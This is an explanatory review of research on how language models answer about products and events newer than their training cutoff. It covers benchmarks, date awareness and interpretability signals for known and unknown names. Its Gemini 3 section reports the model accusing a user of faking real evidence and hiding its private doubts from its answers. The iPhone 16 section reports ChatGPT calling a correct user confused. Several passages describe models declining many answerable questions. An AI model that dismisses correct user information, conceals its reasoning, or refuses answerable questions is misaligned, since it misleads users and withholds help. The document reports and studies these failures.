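*TiEBe* tests how models' knowledge of dated events varies by country. Its questions come from Wikipedia's yearly event pages for 22 countries and the world, and with translations it has 23,446 question-answer pairs in 13 languages. Across the nine models tested, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on questions about 12 of the countries than on questions about the United States. For events before 2023, the models' average accuracy on a country correlated strongly with the size of its economy (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the rankings match exactly).

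This is probably because people have written more about richer countries, or because developers have collected more of the writing about them. If the same holds for products, a model's training data could contain less about a phone sold mainly in Ethiopia than about an American phone launched the same day.

On *TiEBe*, GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 14 points on the full set of questions but by only 2 points on events before 2023. Most of its lead came from newer training data.

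*Entity Cloze By Date*, an early benchmark, tests knowledge of new things rather than new events. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took about 2,100 entities that first appeared between 2017 and 2021, such as the Pixel 4 phone, and blanked out a few words in Wikipedia sentences about them. They measured models' perplexity on the missing words. In a sentence about the language model GPT-2, the missing words are "1.5 billion parameters".

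T5, a model whose training data ended before 2020, had a perplexity of 15.4 for entities from 2017 to 2019 and 19.4 for entities from 2020 and 2021. Adding a one-sentence definition of the entity lowered these figures to 11.7 and 13.6, so the definition helped more with the unfamiliar entities. Comparisons between years are rough because the mix of subjects changes and 2020 has many entries about COVID-19. Only 4% of the entities were products, and the dataset left out entities with Wikipedia articles of under 500 words, which would exclude most minor phones.

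*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a benchmark of 600 questions in four groups. Answers to never-changing questions almost never change, answers to slow-changing questions change over several years, and answers to fast-changing questions change within about a year. Questions in the fourth group have false premises, which a model must point out. NVIDIA's *FreshQA Evaluator*, a guide to running the test, includes an example about the iPhone 9, which Apple never released.

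In FreshQA's terms, a phone's weight is never-changing, the number of phones in the Orrin range is slow-changing, and a phone's current price is fast-changing. FreshQA leaves out questions whose answers are likely to change more than once a week, so it would exclude some shop prices.

However, how often an answer changes is different from how new it is. The Orrin 9's battery capacity will never change, but a model trained before the launch can't have learned it. Vu and colleagues therefore also reported results separately for facts from before and after the start of 2022. Without search, GPT-4 never got more than 15% right on fast-changing questions or on questions about recent facts. It declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, while the version of ChatGPT they tested declined 16%. These results are mainly of historical interest because both models are now old.

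FreshQA is also stricter about numbers than most benchmarks. The graders generally rejected approximate figures, so they would have given no credit for an answer of 5,000 mAh if the battery's true capacity was 5,200 mAh.

### What the existing benchmarks miss

The questions in these benchmarks are mostly about widely covered topics. *LLMLagBench* uses stories that several outlets covered, and *TiEBe* uses events notable enough for a Wikipedia summary of the year. *TiEBe* also instructed the model that wrote its questions to avoid facts that keep changing and "overly specific questions". That would rule out a phone's current price and probably its weight in grams.

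These benchmarks also reveal little about the size of numerical errors. "How many" questions are among the most common in *TiEBe*, but the marking model accepts or rejects each answer as a whole. *LLMLagBench* can give one point for a partly correct answer, based on how many of the main ideas match rather than how close the numbers are. Perplexity depends on the probability of the exact words, so it does not directly reward a number close to the correct one either.

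The few tests that check product specifications don't sort them by launch date. Gupta and Choudhary (2025), in *Fact Grounded Attention*, asked a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, 1,107 questions about attributes such as battery capacity and core count for 47 phones, 52 laptops and 38 electric cars. The model got 6.3% right. But some of the reference answers are doubtful. The test marks "5 seats" wrong for a Tesla Model Y Long Range, which Tesla has sold with either five or seven seats, and lists only 14 CPU cores for Apple's M3 Max chip, which also comes with 16. The results show that a small model can be very poor at specifications, but the exact score deserves little weight.

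Reference answers are also hard to establish for real shopping advice. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, checked whether recommended cars had the drivetrain or transmission that the buyer required. They could determine this for only 390 of 3,129 answers. In many of the others, it was unclear which version of the car was being recommended. The buyers' requests came from early 2019, so the test doesn't cover new cars.

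*Bridging Search and CRM* (2026) describes a product-recommendation system for the Indian online shop Flipkart. Staff compared the memory, storage, battery and camera figures in its output with the shop's listings, and failed the whole recommendation if any figure did not match. They checked launch dates separately and did not group the specification errors by date. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) includes products released in 2026, but it tests how well models search rather than what they remember.

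The closest existing design tests knowledge of the video game *Minecraft*. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 300 questions about features that appeared on the game's wiki after March 31, 2025, and 700 about older ones. They removed questions with words such as "new" or "recently", which would have given the answer away. They also asked the 300 questions without source text to check whether a model had seen the new pages in training.

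One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides, and the correct answer is 4. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 from memory. Qwen3 32B, which had search results about older armor, answered that the item was not recognized in the game and would therefore provide 0. Thakur and colleagues call this second kind of error premise denial, and count it separately from a wrong answer and from "I don't know". For products, the equivalent would be an answer that the Orrin 9 does not exist.

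Across 27 models, neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model admitted that it didn't know. In 8 of the 13 models with switchable extended reasoning, turning it on without search made such admissions less common, by 14 percentage points on average. The models mostly denied the premise instead. These results suggest that a newer model, or one using extended reasoning, is not necessarily safer to ask about a new product, though results for game features may not apply to phones.

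*DeclineCraft* divides its questions at one date, mixes numbers with other facts and does not measure how far off a numeric answer is. No published benchmark appears to test only the numeric attributes of products and group them by launch date relative to a model's cutoff.

### A test that would fill the gap

Most of what is needed to test models on the numeric attributes of recent products already exists. The test would ask about attributes with an official figure for a few hundred real products, each identified by exact version and market. The models would have no search tool. Researchers would group the products by launch date, for example more than a year before the model's training cutoff, six to twelve months before, three to six months before, less than three months before, and after it. Official cutoff dates can be too early or too late, so the researchers would repeat the analysis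 with a measured cutoff.

New products have fewer pages about them, so a benchmark that sorts phones only by launch date can't show whether a low score on recent phones results from their recency or their rarity. The test should also include obscure older phones that appear in the data about as often as popular phones released in the last few weeks before the training cutoff. If a model did equally well on both groups, the number of mentions would explain the low score. If it did worse on the recent phones, something else about recency would matter, such as a lack of variety in the early coverage.

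The count should cover pages that give the figure, not pages that only name the product. Researchers can count these pages for models with public training data. For other models, they would need a substitute, such as the number of matching pages in Common Crawl up to the cutoff.

Scoring would record the exact answer and its distance from the true value, which is 5,200 mAh for the Orrin 9's battery.

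| Answer | Relative error | Exact | Within 5% | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,200 mAh | 0% | yes | yes | correct |
| 5,000 mAh | 3.8% | no | yes | wrong, but close |
| 4,850 mAh | 6.7% | no | no | wrong, figure of the Orrin 8 |
| "I don't know" | none | no | no | abstention |
| "There is no Orrin 9" | none | no | no | premise denial |

The tolerance has to suit the attribute. An error of 2% in battery capacity hardly matters to a buyer, but a processor with 10 cores is a different product from one with 8. A generous tolerance can also make guesses look like knowledge. At 10%, a model that always repeated the previous phone's battery capacity would pass on both the Orrin 8 and the Orrin 9. A benchmark should therefore report the score of that simple strategy alongside the model's, and count only the model's margin over it as evidence that the model learned the figures.

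Benchmarks that test prices need an extra category for outdated answers. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses training cutoffs to separate these answers, which it labels stale recall, from confabulation. A product test could make the same distinction by recording each price and the dates on which it applied.

A benchmark should include some invented products, like the made-up terms and entities in *PhantomBench* (2026). An invented product with a plausible name, such as "Orrin 8 Lite", has no correct figure, so any number a model gives for it is confabulated. Invented products would also help interpret results on real products released after the cutoff. If a model gives figures equally often for both, and is no more accurate on the real ones than the simple strategy, it probably has no information about them. If it does clearly better on the real ones, its training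 data may include leaks or run later than the developer says.

A benchmark should count wrong answers and abstentions separately, because accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 figures right, but one answers every question and gives 80 wrong figures, while the other answers only 25 and gives 5 wrong figures. Both have an accuracy of 20%, but the second is far safer to ask. The wording of the prompt also affects these counts. *LLMLagBench* invites models to say that they don't know, whereas the *TiEBe* prompt only asks for an answer. A product test should use both kinds of prompt, since shoppers rarely tell a model that it can say it doesn't know.

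The test would also have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 50% to 40% between two groups of questions, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 385 independent questions in each group. Ten questions about one phone are not fully independent, because a model that has never read about the phone will probably miss most of them. Too few phones may come out in the three months before a cutoff, so the test would also need to cover laptops, cameras, cars and household appliances.

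A product benchmark would also go out of date quickly, because a product launched after one model's cutoff is likely to be in the next model's training data. The benchmark's answers are likely to be there too if its makers publish them. Thakur and colleagues designed *DeclineCraft* so that others can regenerate it with a later date as the game changes. The makers of a product benchmark would similarly need to add new launches every few months and keep the newest answers private.

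## Whether a model can tell that a product is newer than its knowledge

A model with no training data about the Orrin 9 could still avoid making up a battery capacity for it if it could determine that the phone came out after the model's training cutoff. To do that, it would need its training cutoff date, today's date and the phone's launch date.

Suppose again that the cutoff is the end of July 2025, and that the Orrin 8 launched in mid-June and the Orrin 9 at the end of November. Someone asks about both phones on January 31, 2026. If the model knows its cutoff, the launch dates and the current date, it could conclude that both phones are on sale, that its training data probably contains a little about the Orrin 8, and that it has no reliable figures for the Orrin 9. An error in any of these dates leads to a different answer.

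| Error | Question about the Orrin 8 | Question about the Orrin 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff too early (January 2025) | The model declines, although it may have learned the figure | No harm, because the launch still falls after the cutoff |
| Cutoff too late (December 2025) | Little harm, because the launch still falls before the cutoff | The model treats the phone as one it should know, and denies that it exists or gives a figure |
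| Today's date too early (May 2025) | The model calls the phone unreleased | The model calls the phone unreleased |
| Launch date a year too early | The model overrates how much it has read about the phone | The model gives a figure as if it had learned one |
| Launch date several months too late | The model declines, although it may have learned the figure | The model calls the phone unreleased |

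A developer can state the cutoff in the system prompt. Otherwise the model has to rely on its own account of the cutoff, which *LLMLagBench* found is often wrong. The model can't learn the current date from training, because training ends before anyone uses the model.

The launch date is the hardest to get. The training data doesn't include one for the Orrin 9, so the model has to infer it from the name or get it from the user. The name shows that the phone follows the Orrin 8, but not when it launched. The Orrin 8 came out about a year after the Orrin 7, so a model that extended the pattern would predict a summer 2026 launch for the Orrin 9, and in January it would wrongly infer that the phone was not out yet.

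### The year a model falls back on

Without a date in its input, a model can only rely on the year its training implies. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures that year both from the grammar of a model's sentences and from its answer to a direct question.

Their grammar test gives a model the words "In 1960 there" and records the probabilities of the next word. For 1960 the likely continuation is "was", and for 2040 it is "will". The researchers add up the probabilities of "was" and "were" for the past, and of "is", "are" and "will" for the present and future. They repeat this for every year from 1950 to 2050. The current year, by this test, is the first year y for which

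P(past | y) < P(present or future | y)

If the past forms had 60% of the probability and the other forms had 35% for 2021, but 40% and 55% for 2022, the model's tense-based year would be 2022. The five verb forms together account for more than 90% of the probability on average, so the test omits little of it.

Across 13 base models, the tense-based year differed from the true training data cutoff by 0.85 years on average. The Wikipedia-based perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years on the same models.

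| Base model | Training data cutoff | Tense-based year | Estimate from Wikipedia versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| OLMo2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

For eight of the 13 models, the year that fit their grammar was one or two years before their training cutoff. For four it was the cutoff year, and for one it was a year later. A model whose grammar fits 2024 would treat a phone released in June 2025 as a future product, even though its training data covered the phone.

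The tense-based year comes from the pretraining text. OLMo2, an open model, trains first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, curated one. The tense-based year of its 1B version was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. Counts of how often each year appears with each tense also shifted later from the first collection to the second.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts to ask models directly for the current year, such as a request for a story that begins with that year. Base models gave scattered answers. The answers from the 1B version of OLMo2 averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model gave its answer a probability of only about 6%. Supervised fine-tuning is the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations. After this step, the same model answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with a probability of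 60%.

To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned the same base model on altered conversations. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model gave 2021 for every prompt that yielded a year. When they added 200 to all the years, it gave 2223. Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach a model to give one consistent year, and the years in the example conversations largely determine which one. That year is fixed when post-training ends, so it falls further behind the actual date the longer people use the model.

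The two kinds of year also depend on different parts of the network. In the 7B version of OLMo2, the researchers could change the verb tense by replacing one component of the model's internal activity at the last token of the year. They found no consistent location for the direct question, and the tokens that influenced the answer changed with the question's wording.

### What a date in the prompt changes

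Telling a model the current date may not be enough to make it use that date. van Adrichem and colleagues tested a 1B model with system prompts that said "The current year is" followed by a year, covering all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model had seen such a sentence during fine-tuning. When asked for the year, it repeated the right one in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt in only 1.7%.

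The second figure overstates the problem for shoppers. The tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, so only the 12 target years in that range could match. A rate of 1.7% means about six matches, or roughly half of those 12. Shoppers don't need a model to write as if it were 1900 or 2250, and the prompt seems to have had some effect for dates within a few years of the cutoff.

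Both figures also come from a single small model. Qwen3.5 27B stated the prompted year every time and used a tense consistent with it for 53.3% of the targets. Gemma 3 27B stated the prompted year 29.6% of the time and used a consistent tense for 25.6% of the targets. Editing the model's parameters directly could change either the year it stated or the year its tense implied, but an edit that changed one left the other almost unchanged.

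These results suggest that a model can repeat today's date correctly and still produce text that fits an earlier year. They do not prove that it will then misjudge a product, since the choice between "was" and "will" is a matter of grammar. The study did not test whether models whose choice of tense implies an earlier year deny the existence of more new products.

In one of its smaller experiments, the researchers asked two sizes of OLMo2 for the latest holder of 18 recurring titles, such as host of the Summer Olympics, wording each question three ways. The base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but older one 81% of the time. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. If products followed the same pattern, a base model asked for the newest Orrin phone would usually name the Orrin 7 or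 an older one, even if its training data included the launch of the Orrin 8.

### Dates the user never sees

Many systems already give the model today's date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left the system prompt for GPT-5.1 empty, and the model still had the current date because OpenAI's servers add it. When people run a model themselves, the date often comes from the chat template, the code that formats a conversation into the model's input. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports that templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI insert the date. Llama 3.2's template prints the model's knowledge cutoff directly above today's date, so the only date missing from the comparison is the product's launch date.

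Whether a model receives the current date depends on how someone accesses the model. The IBM and Mistral templates leave the date out if the developer has written a system prompt. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested models through one reseller and found that GPT-5.5 had the date in all seven attempts, while GPT-6 and Kimi K3 did not have it. Two models can therefore be asked the same question about the Orrin 9 when only one of them has the date.

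The date also affects answers that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues ran six models on four benchmarks, changing only the date, which ranged from 2024 to 2026. In the median case, 6.6% of the questions switched between right and wrong, although the overall score moved by only 2.3 percentage points. When they searched for the most disruptive dates of any year, they found some that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by as much as 36.5 points. They attribute the Llama models' losses mostly to refusals. Although these dates were far from the present, a test of product knowledge should still fix the date, because a model's score on the same phones could otherwise change from one day to the next.

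The best evidence on whether a date helps current models comes from Vietnam, which merged its 63 provinces into 34 on July 1, 2025. Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province a given ward, the smallest administrative unit, belongs to. At least 20 had learned about the reform, in the sense that they named the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned it. When the question did not mention it, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers and mostly named the old one.

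Putting today's date in the system prompt often didn't stop models from giving outdated answers. With extended reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. Starting the question with "as of" and a month and year worked clearly better for seven of the eight models compared. When reasoning was on, seven of eight models given that wording never named only the old province. A tool that returns the current date helped little because five of the six models offered it never called it unless instructed to.

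The questions used old addresses, so the old province was arguably correct as a literal answer. To check this, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards using names that also exist after the reform. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 switched to the new provinces, which suggests that their earlier answers were literal responses to the old addresses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names.

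Models have shown similar behaviour with holders of public office. When a model had learned both an old fact and a newer one but preferred the old one, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, 2026) recovered the newer fact 61–81% of the time by putting a date before the question.

By analogy, a model that has learned about the Orrin 8 may still name the Orrin 7 as the maker's current phone. Asking "As of January 2026, what is the newest Orrin phone?" may work better than asking the same question without a date. Nobody seems to have tested this on products. The date can help less with the Orrin 9, because the model has learned nothing about that phone. The date can only make it easier for the model to infer that phones have come out since its cutoff.

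### Gemini 3 and the iPhone 16

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release, and it denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it answered that he had faked them with generative AI and cited small details in the thumbnails as evidence. It also described supposed signs that real Wikipedia entries were machine-written.

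Karpathy then noticed that he had not switched on the search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the date and changed its answer to agree with him. He suspected that he had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, so the model may have received the wrong date or none. Everything he showed it from after its January 2025 cutoff was also missing from its training data.

A missing date does not explain later reports about the released version of Gemini 3. Alice Blair, who writes an AI newsletter, found that the model treated November 18, 2025 as a future date although its system prompt gave it as the current date. Google's summary of the model's reasoning described her newsletter as fiction and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as something the model could not verify. The model then returned the edits she had asked for without mentioning these doubts. In February 2026,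 another user saw it dismiss GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative in its reasoning, even though both names came from its own search results. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable.

Those users saw the doubt only because they opened the model's reasoning. If a model treated a phone as hypothetical in the same way, a shopper might still get a sensible answer, or might get a poor one with no sign of the cause.

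On June 17, 2025, Mat Gallagher, editor of the technology magazine T3, asked ChatGPT for the best phone for a middle-aged man. It recommended the iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max, according to his article *ChatGPT doesn't believe the iPhone 16 Pro exists* (T3, 2025). When he asked about newer models, it said that the iPhone 16 was "expected in Fall 2024". Apple had released that phone nine months earlier, in September 2024.

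He told ChatGPT so and pointed it to his review, but it answered that he seemed confused and that the iPhone 15 series was the latest. When he asked for a picture, it said none existed because Apple had not announced the phone. A differently worded request, for the "best phone", then brought up the iPhone 16 series with pictures.

The phrase "expected in Fall 2024" seems to date from before the launch, when the web had forecasts about the phone but no specifications. The model apparently repeated a forecast without comparing the forecast date with the current date. By June 2025 the forecast date had passed, so a model could have inferred from the rumour alone that the phone was probably on sale. The first answers cited no sources, and the later request may have succeeded because it triggered a web search, though T3 does not establish this.

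In both cases the user supplied correct information and the model rejected it, so a remedy that relies on the shopper to mention that a phone is out may fail. But these are single conversations and don't show how often denial happens. The closest measurements are of premise denial in *DeclineCraft*, which concern a video game rather than products. The Vietnamese results show that models from late 2026 still tend to answer from older facts, but there appear to be no published counts of how often these models deny real products.

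### Whether facts carry dates

A model could handle new products more easily if it stored each fact with its date. One way to test whether a model does this is to tell it to answer using only what people knew before a certain day. If it stores dates accurately, it should be able to leave out later facts.

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, set cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days before an event and asked the models to predict the outcome. They counted a leak whenever the answer matched what later happened. In one of their examples, the imposed date is June 1, 2019, so a list of later iPhones that includes the iPhone 11, 12 and 13 must draw on later knowledge.

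| Model | Leaks, 1 day before the event | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out most outcomes that were a month away but only about half of those that came the next day. This may be because they can date events only to within a few weeks. However, some outcomes are easy to predict a day ahead, and the test counts a correct prediction as a leak. Gemini's leak rate hardly changed with how far away the outcome was, so prediction is less likely to explain its leaks.

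The instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced fewer leaks than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. The date lines in most system prompts resemble the second wording. Instructions also worked better when placed before the question than after it.

Ding and colleagues had GPT-5.4 critique answers by pointing out which facts came from after the cutoff, then trained smaller models to produce the same critiques. The average leak rate of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 76.8% to 0.8%. On a second task, writing encyclopedia-style text from the standpoint of a past date, leaks fell only from 21.8% to 14.0%, while accuracy rose by about five points. Checking a fact against a date therefore seems to be partly a skill that a model can learn, even if its stored facts stay the same.

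In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use dates they know to respect an imposed cutoff. They collected 900 wars, battles and other events since the 13th century, and kept only those whose year the model could state correctly. They then imposed a cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether it had ever occurred, with "no" as the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly in 72.0% of cases on average. Its success rate was 67.3% when the cutoff was the event's own year and 74.9% when it was nine years earlier.

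When the researchers had the model first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years, the average rose to 89.5%. This suggests that the model can retrieve an event's date when prompted but does not automatically take it into account when using the event. The test also depends on how literally a model takes an artificial instruction, since the phrase "ever occurred" encourages a "yes". But the verb-tense study found something similar without any such instruction. When van Adrichem and colleagues named an event without its year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", OLMo2 continued in the past tense, although those games took place more than two years after its training data ended.

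A model can tell much more easily that a question is beyond its knowledge when the question contains a date. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for dated financial figures, such as US inflation in June 2023, and whether they knew each answer or were guessing. For every figure dated after its measured knowledge ended, GPT-5 answered that it did not know. Llama 3.3 70B did so for only 78% of the figures beyond its own limit, and it kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

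GPT-5 was less dependable at reporting whether it knew figures from before its knowledge cutoff. It said it did not know 46% of them, yet it picked the right value for 75% of that group, where guessing would give about 27%. When the researchers told it to answer as of the month before each figure appeared, the share of figures it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy stayed almost the same.

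The same can happen just past an official cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing about anything from November 2023 onward, in line with its stated cutoff, although models sometimes know about the months after their stated cutoff. A model could likewise deny knowing the Orrin 8's battery capacity despite having learned it.

GPT-5's success with later figures may not carry over to the Orrin 9, because the product's name contains no date to compare with the cutoff. Adding the release date, as in "the Orrin 9, released in November 2025", might make a model more likely to say that it doesn't know. This is a guess based on the financial results, and the iPhone case shows that a model can also reject such information.

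### Denying a real product and accepting an invented one

A model can't easily distinguish the real Orrin 9 from an invented "Orrin 8 Lite", because its training data describes neither and both names fit the maker's range. It will deny that the Orrin 9 exists if it treats every unfamiliar name as false. If it instead accepts every plausible name, it will treat the Orrin 8 Lite as real and may go on to give it a battery capacity.

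If a model always denies that unfamiliar phones exist, or always accepts that they do, how often it is wrong depends on what people ask. Suppose 100 people ask about phones missing from the training data, and 90 of those phones are real new releases while 10 are misremembered or invented names. Denying them all would be wrong 90 times, and accepting them all would be wrong 10 times. Just after the cutoff, when few new phones exist, the numbers might be reversed. A year later, most unfamiliar names that fit an existing range probably belong to real products. Today's date therefore helps in estimating how likely an unfamiliar phone is to be real, even when the model has no launch date for it.

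A test that covers only one of the errors can reward a model for making the other. A model that denied that any unfamiliar phone existed would get a perfect score on invented products but be wrong about every phone launched since its cutoff. The errors also harm buyers differently. Accepting an invented phone gives the buyer a specification for something they cannot buy. Denying a real phone does not give them a false battery capacity, but it can steer them to an older phone, as ChatGPT did when it recommended the iPhone 15 Pro.

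A model can avoid both errors without deciding whether the phone exists. It could answer that its training data ends in July 2025, that it has no information about an Orrin 9, and that the phone may have come out since. To give this answer, the model must identify its own cutoff and recognise that it has no information about the phone, but it does not need the launch date.

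## Why an unfamiliar product name still gets an answer

A model trained on no text about the Orrin 9 could respond that it lacks information, if it has an internal signal that separates names it has facts about from names it does not. Language models do contain such signals, and post-training appears to connect them to refusals. But the signals respond to names rather than to individual facts, so they may fail when a product's name is mostly familiar.

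### Signals for known and unknown names

As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer of the network updates. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

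Here x is the activation, each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that direction, and b is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction error and the number of strengths above zero, so only a few of the many thousands of directions are active for any one token. A direction together with its strength is called a latent, and many latents are active only on one recognisable kind of text.

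Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied ready-made sparse autoencoders to two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and to Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the models for attributes such as a film's director or a city's population. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

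A latent's separation score is the difference between how often it is active on the last token of known names and how often it is active on the last token of unknown names. A latent active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 65 percentage points. The latents that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another was active on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

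Word predictability alone does not seem to explain when these latents are active. The researchers compared each latent's activity with the probability the model had assigned to each token in a large sample of web text, and the correlations were below 0.07 in all three models.

The study included 283 songs released after August 2024, which the researchers gave as the models' knowledge cutoff. Of everything the study tested, these songs are the most similar to post-cutoff products.

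| Model | "Unknown" latent active on new songs | "Known" latent active on new songs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The latents tend to activate as expected, but the "unknown" latent did not activate on almost half of the new songs in the Gemma models and about a quarter in Llama. New songs often reuse ordinary phrases or older titles, which may explain some of the misses. Most new phone names also reuse a brand and a number that the model has seen before.

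### What the signals do

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the signals affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation while the model reads a question. They used the post-trained version of Gemma 2 2B, which already declined some questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" latent made it decline almost all of them, and could also make it decline questions about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" latent made refusals slightly less common. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but strengthening the "known" latent made it invent an answer.

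The researchers also altered the model's parameters so that no layer could write in the direction of the "unknown" latent, which made refusals much rarer. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which has had no training in declining questions, yet their latents changed how often the post-trained model refused. Post-training therefore seems to use a signal that the base model already had.

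The signals also affect how the model recalls facts. Attention heads move information between tokens. In a question about a person or thing, early heads gather the name into its last token, and later heads carry attributes from that token to the end of the text, where the model produces its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads raised the likelihood of "Clippers" and "Raptors", two teams he has played for. The later heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" latent reduced their attention to known names, and strengthening the "known" latent increased their attention to unknown ones.

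Steering provides limited evidence. The researchers added a direction about twice as large as the activation itself, and the effects on refusals were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, strengthening the "known" latent didn't reduce refusals at all. Also, a model may not rely on a direction in normal use even if adding that direction can push it into a behaviour. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same two Gemma 2 2B latents with this distinction in mind. The experiment that altered parameters is better evidence than steering that the "unknown" latent matters in normal use, because it removed a signal instead of adding an unusually strong one.

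Asking a model directly whether it knows something gives a less reliable answer. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B "Are you sure you know" followed by an entity's name. The model favoured "yes" over "no" even for unknown entities, and steering changed this preference only slightly. A shopper who asks "Do you know the Orrin 9?" may therefore get a yes from a model that has no figures for it.

### A refusal that familiar names suppress

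In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how recognition and refusal are connected in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older model. They used attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in a companion paper. The method replaces parts of the network with a more interpretable component that closely imitates them. Researchers can then trace which of the component's features, similar to latents, led to a particular word in the output.

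One test question asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model didn't recognise. When the model was run as a base model, continuing a sentence about him, it wrote "pickleball". As an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of such a person. The graph for the apology contained "can't answer" features that the conversation format appeared to switch on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them.

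In the question about Michael Jordan, features that represent known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers activated those features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

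By this account, the post-trained model declines to answer by default, and a familiar name overrides that default. The account covers only part of what happens inside the model, because activating the features for unfamiliar names alone did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong to have an effect.

The most useful case for products is one where the model recognised the name but could not recall the answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. Several of the features for known people and answers were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough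 to remove the default refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper of his.

The same could easily happen with the Orrin 8. Suppose a model has learned who makes the phone and when it launched, but not its battery capacity. By Ferrando's rule, two correct attributes would make the phone a known entity. The signal would then be right about the phone in general but wouldn't help with the figure the shopper wants.

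A signal about the whole question would be more useful. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in a related model, Gemma 2B, using only questions that it had answered. They found a latent whose activation, before the model had written anything, tended to differ between questions it then answered correctly and those it got wrong. For a pair with one question of each kind, this activation could be used to identify the wrongly answered one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In ordinary text, the latent was active on statements about missing information, such as a notice that a game's platforms were still to be announced. It could plausibly also signal that the model has never read a phone's specifications, but the researchers did not test it on products.

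### A familiar brand with a new number

"Orrin 9" combines a brand that appears on thousands of training pages with a number that fits the series. A model that has read about the Orrin 5, 6, 7 and 8 may treat the new name as familiar, even though it has no facts about the phone. If so, the "known" signal would weaken the default refusal and direct the later attention heads toward a name that carries only general associations with Orrin phones. This is an inference from experiments on the names of people, films and songs.

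Some evidence suggests that a model could instead treat "Orrin 9" as unknown. The "unknown" latent was still active on "20 Angry Men", which differs from a famous title only in its number. But only one number normally comes before "Angry Men", while several numbers follow "Orrin" in the training data, so a new number should be less surprising after "Orrin".

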